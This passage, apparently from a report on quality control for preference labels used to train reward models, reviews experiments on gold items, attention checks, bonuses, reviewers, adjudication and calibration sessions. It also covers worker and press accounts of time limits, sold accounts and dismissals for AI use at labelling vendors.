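A developer can also choose the answer first and build the item around it. Oleson and colleagues (2011) did this for crowdsourcing in *Programmatic Gold*. They audited finished work to see which mistakes people made, then altered existing items to create new test questions containing those mistakes. For preferences, a developer could copy a good response and change one fact in the copy, or pad it with repetition. The original is then better regardless of how a reward model scores it, and the padded pairs would expose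 annotators who always choose the longer response. The copies would need some rewording, since two nearly identical responses would stand out from normal work.

### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues tested their gold items on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each annotator chose the safer response in each of nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. Two of the pairs were gold items, and the other seven were used to measure accuracy.

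For 45 annotators, the test items were gold items, the two pairs the reward model ranked highest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs as attention checks, with an added line stating which response to select. Everyone received a fixed payment and could earn a bonus of half that amount by getting both test items right. Both groups read in the instructions that the bonus depended on a check that looked like the other questions.

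| Test items | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that real gold items are better at telling good annotators from weak ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, or about 0.3 of a question per annotator. If each answer counts as an independent trial, that difference has a standard error of at least 5 points, so it could easily be chance. The 11.1-point gap is less likely to be chance, so passing the gold items probably did predict better work on the other pairs.

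The attention checks may also have been flawed. The researchers picked the required response at random, so the added line sometimes required annotators to select the harmful one. In one example, a user wanted to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and the required response explained how. An annotator who followed the main instruction, to choose the safer response, would have failed the check and lost the bonus.

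The researchers also limited the seven scored pairs to ones where a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 0.9. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with a reward model and earlier annotators on fairly clear safety questions. Some of the pairs still look debatable. In one, the user wants to shame a political opponent in a debate, and both responses advise on how to do it.

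Since everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more careful. The gap between those who pass and those who fail shows how well a test sorts annotators, which is useful for deciding whom to keep. The researchers did not train a reward model, so they did not test whether keeping those annotators improves one.

### When gold items teach a bias

Gold items can also change how people answer. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who judged whether products matched a search query. In the test data, the right answer was "not matching" 82.67% of the time. Each worker started with 20 training questions and then got five more for every 20 ordinary items. After a mistake, the worker saw the right answer and the reason for it.

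The researchers randomly assigned 255 workers to five mixes of training questions, and 116 passed the initial training. The share of questions whose right answer was "Not matching" ranged from 8% to 84% across the mixes. Individual workers' accuracy rose with this share, from 69.0% in the lowest mix to 79.0% in the highest.

Majority votes gave a different ranking. The best result, 87.67%, came from a nearly even mix, with 47% "not matching" answers. The mix closest to the real data reached 85%, little better than answering "not matching" every time.

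Le and colleagues suggest that workers learn which answer is common and then miss the exceptions. This would explain why the vote helped less. If five people all expect "not matching", they overlook the same good matches, and a vote can't correct an error that most of them share. A reward model trained on these labels would keep the error too. Each mix ran only once, with 17 to 37 trained workers, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

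In preference work, the equivalent of a common answer is a feature that usually marks the winner, such as length or position on the screen. Suppose the longer response is correct in 80% of gold items. An annotator who always picks the longer response then has an 88% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, compared with 17% if the gold items are balanced. The vendor would be selecting annotators with this habit even if it never told them their results. This is a reason to depart from Liu and colleagues' second criterion. Gold items should look like normal work, but the longer response should win only about half of them, however often it wins in the rest of the data.

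Gold items teach annotators more when annotators are told their results. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports that openly showing gold items to workers who drew boxes around objects in images improved their accuracy by 7%. The feedback could only help in that task because each box has a correct position. In preference annotation, feedback can teach annotators a rule the developer wants, such as checking facts before style, but it also teaches them any bias in the answer key.

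Workers can come to recognise gold items, so projects usually draw them from a large pool and keep replacing them.

### When a bonus improves the work

Theories of bonus pay assume that annotators can do better work by trying harder. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested this assumption with randomised trials on Mechanical Turk. Workers earned $0.50 for a task, and some could earn another $1 for good results.

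| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling errors in an article | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Deciding whether two images are identical | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | No clear link | No significant effect |
| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No clear link | No significant effect |

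Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They had more room on the speech task, where accuracy was 75.4%, but a bonus doesn't help people hear a word they can't make out. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay before offering any bonus. If people who spend longer on the task do no better, a bonus probably won't help.

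A $0.05 bonus did little to improve proofreading, but larger bonuses helped. Giving everyone the extra $1 without conditions also produced 1.3 more corrections, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. The unconditional payment may have helped partly because workers always fear having their work rejected. When workers were promised payment for finding a single error, those with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors.

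Later trials on tasks closer to AI evaluation have mostly found small effects or none. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures they were told an AI had extracted from company reports. Half were offered £0.75 on top of their £1.95 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they were no more accurate than the other half. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but they also suspect that people were already doing their best. Annotators caught 82% of simple errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. Better instruction seems more likely than money to help with the latter.

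In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted raters scored 68.9% with a bonus for accuracy and 67.3% without one, a difference well within chance. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilots and found that scores were about 3 points higher in the one that offered a small payment per correct answer. The researchers had worried that the payment would tempt people to look up answers with Google or ChatGPT, but they saw no sign of it.

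Extra effort improves preference labels for some pairs more than others. If one response contains a false claim, an annotator who takes five minutes to check it will often give a better label than one who takes thirty seconds. Anthropic's early workers, who often preferred replies with broken links, might have done better with a bonus for catching broken links. But no amount of effort settles whether a short or a long answer about necklaces is better. A bonus therefore makes most sense when the gold items contain errors that take some work to find. If the items are so easy that nearly everyone passes, the bonus rewards very little extra effort.

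Bonuses can instead reward agreement between annotators, which requires no answer key. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared incentive schemes on a content-analysis task and found that most had weak effects. Accuracy improved when workers had to think about how their peers would respond and their pay depended on it. This makes sense when a question has a right answer, because careful people tend to converge on it. On preference pairs, the same scheme would pay an annotator who dislikes padding to choose the padded response whenever they expect colleagues to choose it. Agreement would rise, and the reward model would learn to favor padding more strongly.

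### Do attention checks still work?

The correct answer to an attention check is written into the item, so researchers don't have to find a question whose answer is certain. But people pass and fail for reasons other than attention. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed a survey experiment with four such checks. One asked for respondents' favourite colour but told them to select red and green whatever their preference. Pass rates ranged from 69% to 81%, and the correlation between results on any two checks was only 0.41 to 0.47. If each check had measured attention perfectly, and attention had stayed constant through the survey, the same people would have passed all four.

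Several combinations of attentive and inattentive people could produce figures like these. For example, 70% of respondents might read carefully and pass 95% of checks, while the other 30% pass a third of them. In that case, careful readers would make up about one in seven of the people who fail a given check, and inattentive people would make up about one in eight of those who pass it.

Using several checks helps a good deal. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had people label online posts in bundles of 30, with three attention checks in each, and dropped the labels of anyone who failed two of the three. With the pass rates in the example above, this rule would remove 74% of inattentive people and fewer than 1% of attentive ones, if mistakes on different checks are independent. Nakamura and Imai show that three checks are also enough to estimate what share of respondents is attentive,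 under a similar assumption.

Researchers can also look for inattention in the ordinary answers. In *Learning to Pay Attention*, Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026) scored how well each person's answers fit together across nine survey datasets. Even simple models could separate attentive from inattentive people when a survey had several overlapping questions about the same thing. Preference projects rarely have that overlap, since each pair usually concerns a different prompt.

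Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) report in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* that AI agents can now pass standard attention checks. A pass therefore no longer shows that a person read the item. Gold items chosen by a reward model may be no better at exposing AI help, because the chatbot an annotator consults is likely to prefer the same responses as the reward model on very clear pairs. Annotators who use the same chatbot would also agree closely with each other, which would look like good work on an agreement dashboard.

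In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how often Prolific workers use ChatGPT on studies by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their work records. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% had used it on a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time.

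The existing controls did little to filter out AI-assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of them, about the same rate as for other submissions. They approved all 60 assisted submissions for which the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and a payment decision was on record. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, but Prolific's detector covers only open-ended text. A preference label is a fixed answer, so the detector would miss AI assistance unless the annotator also had to write a reason.

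At a rate of 1%, the damage to a reward model would probably be small. Even if the chatbot chose differently from a careful annotator on 30% of pairs, only about 0.3% of labels would change. The true rate could be higher, because the histories covered only ChatGPT and most of the workers also used other AI services. It could also be higher on other platforms, because Prolific is one of the better ones for data quality. The rate also depends on whom a vendor happens to hire, because 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate would have been 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies.

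## Experiments with reviewers, adjudication and calibration sessions

Gold items test annotators only on pairs whose answers the vendor already knows. On other pairs, the vendor needs another person's judgement. It can have a reviewer check finished labels, have an adjudicator decide when two annotators disagree, or hold calibration sessions in which annotators compare their reasons. All three tend to raise agreement, partly because they let one person's answer influence another's.

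### How a reviewer tier works

The vendor can hire experts as reviewers or promote annotators to the role. If it promotes those who agree most with their colleagues, it will get reviewers who share the majority's habits. Promoting annotators based on their results on gold items is safer, provided the answer key is sound.

Annotators' opinions of their own work are a poor basis for promotion. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to review products they owned, and asked some of them to grade their own writing from 1 to 9. These workers' grades were on average 1.8 points higher than an expert's. Crowd workers didn't grade each other's writing reliably either. Weighted kappa between the crowd's ratings and the expert's was 0.20, compared with 0.41 between the expert and a freelance copy editor.

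The vendor also chooses what share of labels to review. HelpSteer2 required at least two reviews of every rating, while a spot audit corrects only the labels in its sample. If review raises the accuracy of the labels it covers by 8 percentage points, reviewing a quarter of the dataset raises overall accuracy by 2 points.

In a blind review, the reviewer labels the pair without seeing the annotator's answer, and someone has to settle any disagreement. In an open review, the reviewer sees the answer and approves or changes it. Open review is quicker, but a reviewer may approve an answer they would not have chosen on their own.

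Some projects let annotators appeal against a reviewer's decision, as OpenAI did when it had people summarise books. An appeal can restore a correct label that the reviewer overturned, but it can't help with errors the reviewer missed, because annotators have no reason to appeal against an approval.

### How much accuracy review adds

Suppose an annotator is right on 80 of 100 pairs. A reviewer catches 60% of the 20 errors, which corrects 12 labels, and overturns 5% of the 80 correct labels, which spoils 4. Accuracy becomes 80 + 12 − 4, or 88%. In general:

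gain = error rate × share of errors caught − (1 − error rate) × share of correct labels overturned

The gain shrinks when the reviewer tends to approve what is already there:

| Reviewer's behaviour | Errors caught | Correct labels overturned | Labels changed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every pair carefully | 60% | 5% | 16% | 88% |
| Approves half the labels without reading | 30% | 2.5% | 8% | 84% |
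| Accepts most wrong answers as plausible | 20% | 5% | 8% | 80% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The share of labels that reviewers approve rises from 84% to 100% down the table, while the benefit of review falls to zero. A vendor that reports a high approval rate may therefore have excellent annotators or inattentive reviewers. The two middle reviewers each change 8% of labels, but only one of them improves accuracy, by 4 points.

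Even a careful reviewer can lower accuracy if the annotator is already accurate enough. When an annotator is right on 95% of pairs, the same reviewer corrects 3 labels in 100 but makes almost 5 correct labels wrong, so accuracy falls to about 93%. At these rates, review improves accuracy only when the annotator is wrong on more than about 8% of pairs.

A vendor can find out which case applies by adding known correct and known incorrect labels to the review queue. These serve as gold items for reviewers and let the vendor measure missed errors and wrongly overturned labels separately.

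### Do reviewers lean towards the first answer?

Survey researchers call open review "dependent verification". Beck and colleagues based their hypotheses on earlier work in that field, which suggests that checkers accept a given answer to save effort, rely on shortcuts and let their opinion of the source affect their judgement. Their experiment, which gave each participant ten emissions figures, works like an open review with planted errors.

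Half the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct answers. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. Review forms can have the same imbalance if approval takes one click and rejection needs a written reason. The extra work did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, but it would if most of the rejections it prevented were justified.

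Attitudes to the source mattered too. Participants who thought well of AI missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. Early impressions seemed to matter less. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to how people judged the other seven.

That result is relevant to a warning in *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time quickly form an opinion of its quality. Three figures from an AI may be too few for reviewers to form such an opinion, and they may think differently about a colleague. Mixing several annotators' labels in the queue and hiding their names would be an easy precaution.

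Review also changes the mix of errors that remain. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of simple slips, about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, and 31% of misunderstood rules. If an annotator made 10 slips and 10 misunderstandings, a reviewer with the same catch rates would leave about 2 slips and 7 misunderstandings. Almost four fifths of the remaining errors would then be misunderstandings, up from half, and these are systematic errors, the kind a reward model learns.

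The figure in one table was correct, but people needed to know two ways of counting emissions from electricity to see why, and only 21% accepted it. Reviewers who don't understand a rule better than the annotators can spoil many good labels.

### Vote, expert or discussion

Adjudication begins with a disagreement. Suppose two annotators are each right on 80% of pairs and make errors independently. They will both be right on 64 pairs in 100, both be wrong on 4 and disagree on 32. The final accuracy depends on who settles those 32:

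| Method | Assumed accuracy on the 32 disputed pairs | Accuracy on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote with a third annotator | 80% | 89.6% |
| An expert decides | 90% | 92.8% |
| The two annotators discuss the pair | 70% | 86.4% |

Disputed pairs are usually harder than average, so a third annotator would probably do worse than 80% on them. None of the methods corrects the 4 pairs that both annotators get wrong, and that number grows if the annotators share a bias. If both overrate long answers, for example, they make many of the same mistakes, and few of those mistakes go to adjudication because the annotators agree.

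An expert's decision is useful when the expert knows something the annotators don't, such as whether a medical claim is true. If the annotators disagree about how long an answer about necklaces should be, the expert's decision is just one more preference, and it overrides theirs. A vote reflects more people's preferences, though it doesn't record how they were divided.

Which pairs reach adjudication also depends on the annotation format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label the same 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset in two ways, once by choosing between two responses and once by rating each response separately. The sets of items with serious disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. Some of the disputed pairs might therefore only need to be labeled again in a different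 format, without an expert.

### Experiments in which workers argue

Discussion has the best experimental support on questions with a correct answer. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The rules were intricate. For example, a national politician counted as living in the country, but someone who worked in a city didn't necessarily count as living there. The researchers chose sentences that earlier workers had found especially difficult.

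In one comparison, 51 workers only answered questions, while another 116 answered, wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their answer. The first group's accuracy was 59%. The second group's was 66% before reading the opposing argument and 71% at the end, so more than half of the gain came before that step. Writing a justification may have made people think harder, although the researchers couldn't rule out that the extra work had driven away weaker workers.

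In an early version, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from correct answers as good arguments moved towards them. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading arguments written by Drapeau and colleagues, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be towards the correct answer. Final accuracy was higher with the researchers' arguments, at 80% against 71%, though chance could explain the difference.

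The full system used arguments only after a disagreement and kept only workers who wrote their justifications in relatively complex language. For the same money, it reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that gives reliable workers more weight. Adding voters hardly helped because most people made the same mistake. The researchers had picked questions that would produce such shared mistakes, the situation in which argument has the greatest advantage over a vote.

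*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) replaced a one-off written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On similar questions, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points from each worker's starting level, compared with 6.8 points for the written argument. Selecting workers by the complexity of their writing didn't improve quality, so the researchers used a training quiz instead.

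The chats took a worker 225 seconds on average, against 14 seconds for reading and answering a written argument. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is worthwhile for ordinary training data, where buying more labels of lower quality may be cheaper. They recommend argument for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. In preference work, it would therefore be better suited to building gold items or settling factual disputes than to labelling every pair.

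The effect of discussion is harder to judge when there is no correct answer. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 workers to discuss two tasks. One used the same kind of question about where people had lived or died, and the other asked whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. Workers first answered alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three with one dissenter and gave each group two rounds of written chat. Afterward, each worker chose a final answer privately. Workers could also call the case irresolvable.

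On the factual task, discussion improved individual accuracy. Two smaller groups, of 26 and 24 workers, reconsidered their answers without discussion, and neither improved detectably, even though one group had seen how other workers voted. This suggests that accuracy improved because people exchanged reasons, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups that small.

Workers on the sarcasm task were about as likely to reach a consensus as those on the factual task, after the researchers allowed for other factors. Five earlier annotators had split three to two on each sarcasm case, and there was no answer key to show whether the consensus was right. Groups were less likely to agree when members called the case subjective or blamed a vague definition. Workers also had a financial reason to agree, because the researchers had offered a bonus if everyone in a group chose the expert's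 answer. The researchers eventually paid it to every group that agreed on one of the two labels.

Schaekermann and colleagues found little sign that dissenters simply gave in. Groups that began split two to one ended with the original majority's answer about half the time. The other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so dissenters won the majority over less often than that. A preference project could also let groups leave a case unresolved, and keep the original split in the data instead of forcing a winner.

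### AI suggestions and AI critics

An AI model can suggest labels to reviewers or critique each response for them, but it may give every reviewer the same mistaken advice.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, five people labelled the themes in each of 200 conversation excerpts. When they worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When they saw the suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five rose from 8% to 38% when the software highlighted the suggestions in advance. A project that tracked only agreement could mistake this effect for a large improvement in quality.

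Evaluating GPT-4 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions would also have overestimated the model. Its labels scored 0.47 against the unassisted majority, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.79 against the majority that had seen its suggestions. One theme, people basing vaccination decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

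The annotators weren't obviously careless. They failed simple comprehension questions no more often with suggestions than without. They felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work faster, partly because they also had to rate them. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), another study of people who labelled text with AI help, annotators questioned the suggestions at first and grew more comfortable with them over time. The tasks in both studies left a lot of room for interpretation, as preference pairs often do.

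A critique can be safer than a suggested label if it gives the reviewer something to check. The reviewer can look up a date that the critic says is wrong, whereas a reviewer told that one response is more thorough may just accept the critic's taste. Persuasive writing is a risk here, because Drapeau and colleagues found that their own well-written arguments persuaded more people to change their answers without making those changes any more accurate.

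Using several AI critics may not solve the problem. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than human annotators did, but that their labels matched human preferences only moderately well. It would be prudent to record reviewers' answers both before and after they see the critique. With planted errors in the queue, a developer could then count how often reviewers changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the critique, and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

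### Why agreement after discussion counts for less

Agreement between two annotators is better evidence that a label is right when they judge independently. If each is right 80% of the time and they choose independently, a label they agree on is right 94% of the time (64 / (64 + 4)). If the second annotator always copies the first, they agree on every pair, but the label is still right only 80% of the time. If the second copies on half the pairs and judges independently on the rest, a label they agree on is right about 86% of the time.

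Discussion can do more than lead one person to copy the other's label, because one may point out a false claim that the other missed. This may improve the final label, as it did in the experiments on factual questions. But their agreement afterwards adds little evidence that the label is right, since one of them changed the other's mind. For example, the higher agreement among OpenAI's researchers after discussion doesn't show how much their judgement had improved.

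A project should therefore calculate kappa from the labels people gave before they talked, even if it trains the reward model on the labels they gave afterwards. The same applies to open review and to labels made with a shared AI suggestion.

### What happens in a calibration session

A calibration session tries to change how annotators will judge future pairs. A full version has five steps:

1. Annotators label the same set of pairs without seeing one another's answers.
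2. They compare their reasons on the pairs that divided them. One annotator may have chosen a polished answer with a wrong date, for example, while another chose a plain answer that was correct.
3. The developer or a senior reviewer makes a ruling, such as that a factual error outweighs better style.
4. The ruling goes into the guidelines, with an example, so that people who missed the session can follow it.
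5. Annotators label a new set of pairs blind, and the project compares the results with the first set.

A retest after a calibration session needs new pairs because annotators can remember the rulings on the old ones. The new pairs should be about as difficult as the old ones. A second group that had no session should also label both sets, since agreement can rise through practice alone.

It is unclear whether discussing some items helps workers answer new ones. Chen and colleagues gave workers a few new questions to answer alone after the experiment. On the factual task, workers who had taken part in live discussions got 73.9% right, compared with 69.3% after written arguments and 66.7% with no argument. These differences could easily be due to chance. Workers often said they understood the task better after discussing it. The researchers had designed the chats to settle particular questions,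 so a session built around general rules might teach more.

Dow and colleagues tested feedback directly, though on writing instead of judging. One group of workers received no feedback on their six product reviews, one graded its own work against a checklist, and one received an expert's assessment while the task was still going on. An expert who didn't know which group each person was in rated the results:

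| Feedback | People included in the analysis | Average rating out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 of 67 | 5.69 |
| Own assessment with a checklist | 20 of 67 | 6.35 |
| Expert's assessment | 36 of 73 | 6.01 |

The checklist did at least as well as the expert, who spent about 60 hours on assessments. But many more people left the two feedback groups than the group without feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that weak workers may have quit when they realised someone would assess them. The analysis also excluded early dropouts from the feedback groups but not from the other group. Some of the gain could therefore come from selection rather than feedback. Ratings by other crowd workers showed no clear difference between the groups.

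There is less evidence on preference pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students attended a one-hour interactive training session before they started, and kappa for their choices was 0.40. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the researchers deliberately kept the instructions general to allow for personal interpretation. Still, the result shows that an hour of training doesn't guarantee high agreement when nobody decides what "better" means.

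A successful retest does not show what the annotators learned. Suppose they are initially right on 75% of pairs, with independent errors, so any two of them agree 62.5% of the time. One session might correct a misunderstanding and raise their accuracy to 90%. A different session might instead teach them to choose the longer response whenever they are unsure, which they do on 52% of pairs. The longer response is right on half of those pairs.

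| After the session | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding corrected | 82% | 90% |
| Longer response chosen when unsure | 82% | 62% |

Because the agreement figures are identical, the project can tell the two sessions apart only by checking the labels against evidence from outside the session. For factual questions, it could use pairs in which one response contains a known error and the correct response is shorter as often as it is longer. For questions of taste, it could use the choices of intended users who never saw the new guidelines. If annotators agree more with one another after the session but no more with those users, they have probably learned a shared convention.

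## What workers and reporters say about quality control in large labelling operations

In the experiments on gold items and reviewers, the researchers usually knew the right answers and could count mistakes. Vendors that manage thousands of annotators rarely publish such counts, so most public evidence about them comes from journalists, unions, campaigners and workers. A leaked document or a worker's account can show that a control failed and how, but not how common the failure is, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. It also can't show how the failure affected any model. Many of these workers write answers or grading criteria instead of comparing responses, though often for the same vendors and under similar rules.

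### Spam and sold accounts at Scale AI

*Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, Sam Blum's June 2025 report in the business magazine *Inc.*, draws on Scale's internal documents. It reports that contractors working on Google's AI models submitted gibberish and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. Techmeme's summary, *Internal docs*, describes the contractors as unqualified and Scale as struggling to contain the spam. Yet the sociologist Antonio Casilli notes in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* that Scale had positioned itself as a premium alternative to low-paid data labelling.

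These documents concern what contractors sent to Scale. If Scale removed the spam before delivery, Google did not train its models on it. Gibberish is the easiest spam to remove because anyone who opens the file can see it, but the equivalent in preference work, a random click, looks the same as a considered choice.

A screening test doesn't help if the person who passes it sells the account. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigator using an invented identity paid $70 for an account on Outlier, Scale's platform for freelancers. The seller claimed that the account earned $35 an hour. One group where people arranged such deals had about 1,000 members.

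Gold items test whoever is doing the work, but after an account is sold, the first owner's record can hide the buyer's mistakes. If the owner got 78 of 80 gold items right and the buyer guesses on the next 20 and gets 10 right, the account's overall score is still 88%. So a vendor should look at recent answers separately.

### Time limits at Mercor

Mercor hires professionals to produce training data, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article.

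The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature that The Verge and *New York Magazine* published in March 2026. It also appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some of the workers wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. One worker also rated real conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

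Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that as a Mercor project went on, the requirements grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. One retail specialist had to write requests that an AI model would fail. Her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked chatbots how to change her request so that they would fail it, and had another chatbot make the text sound more human.

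OpenAI paid by the hour to discourage rushing, but a cap on paid time removes most of that protection. At $40 an hour, for example, a task capped at three and a half hours pays at most $140, so someone who needs eight hours to do it properly earns $17.50 an hour.

Another worker, a television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris, worked under software that recorded his time to the second. If he didn't type for several minutes, it asked whether he had been working. He saw colleagues mention in the group chat that a hard task had run over the time limit, and by the next day they were gone. He began reading instructions with the timer off, and when he went over the limit he stopped the timer and finished unpaid.

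When annotators do unpaid reading, the vendor's records understate how long tasks take. If a task takes an hour to do carefully and annotators do the first 20 minutes with the timer off, the vendor records 40 minutes. A 45-minute limit then looks generous, and a newcomer who reads the instructions with the timer on looks slow. The inactivity prompts are also badly suited to preference pairs, because comparing two long responses is mostly reading.

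The way managers release tasks adds to the pressure. On one project, they announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers raced each other while a progress bar counted the remaining tasks down to zero. An annotator who reads slowly loses the next task to someone faster. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes an exchange from the feature in which a worker asked whether there would be time to sleep. Nobody answered, and the workers swapped tips for staying awake. A vendor could check how this affects the labels by comparing gold-item scores from early and late in a shift.

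The companies defend the software as necessary for recording hours accurately and preventing cheating, by which they mean the use of AI. They also have few other ways to check such long tasks, so they depend heavily on reviewers. Even if these tasks had fixed answers, telling a good annotator from a somewhat careless one would take roughly 100 gold items, or 350 hours of work at three and a half hours each.

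Reviewers can face the same incentive to hurry. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, says that Outlier pays its workers by the task. If a vendor also pays reviewers this way, a reviewer who takes one minute to approve each task at a glance would earn six times as much per hour as one who takes six minutes to check it carefully.

### A survey of US data workers

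*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives some idea of whether such complaints extend beyond one company. It combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | Of those given an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work |
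| Training | 87% regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training |
| Waiting | 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks |
| Pay for waiting | 30% received pay when no tasks were available |
| Hourly pay | The median was $15 |

If the 160 people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 87% would be about 5 percentage points, but this doesn't account for the possibility that dissatisfied workers were more willing to answer a union's survey. The survey also covers other data workers, such as people who rate search results. It is good evidence that poor training and tight limits occur at more than one employer, but weak evidence of exactly how common they are in preference labelling.

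Poor training is likely to cause systematic errors as well as random ones. An annotator who compares two answers about tax law without knowing the subject may choose the one that is longer, better formatted or more confidently worded.

Workers may also have to learn the guidelines without pay. Casilli says in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that people on these platforms mostly train themselves in their own time. Annotators who aren't paid to read long guidelines have a reason to skim them, so a vendor may improve the labels more by paying for an hour of reading than by adding another round of tests.

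The union and TechEquity list unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their work. Annotators who don't know how they will be scored may guess what the reviewer wants instead of following the guidelines. That would raise their agreement with the reviewer, including on pairs where the reviewer is wrong.

### Dismissals for using AI

All the vendors in Dzieza's account forbid workers to use AI. On 22 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people, had lost their jobs for using AI. The article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two of them knew of dismissals for AI use, and one of those two said it happened all the time. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said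 was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. A company spokesperson replied that Mercor's contracts prohibit the use of language models, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

Confirming that a worker used AI is difficult. One internal document told reviewers not to use AI detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they were to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Contractors also posted examples in a group chat and asked whether AI had written them. One contractor said the answer was usually yes, but people mostly post examples they already suspect, and nobody in the chat could check the answer.

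Most of these signs, like Prolific's detector, apply only to writing. If annotators must give a reason for each label, a reviewer can inspect the reason but still not know whether the annotator or a chatbot chose the label. The reviewer may suspect an annotator who judged the pair personally and used AI only to tidy up the English, and miss one who copied the chatbot's choice and typed a clumsy sentence to justify it. Speed is also a poor sign of AI use when the vendor removes people for being slow.

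The risk of wrongly accusing annotators of using AI depends heavily on how many of them do. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use in only 1% of Prolific submissions. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of workers on a single writing task that chatbots do well, and the second is a share of submissions across many kinds of study.

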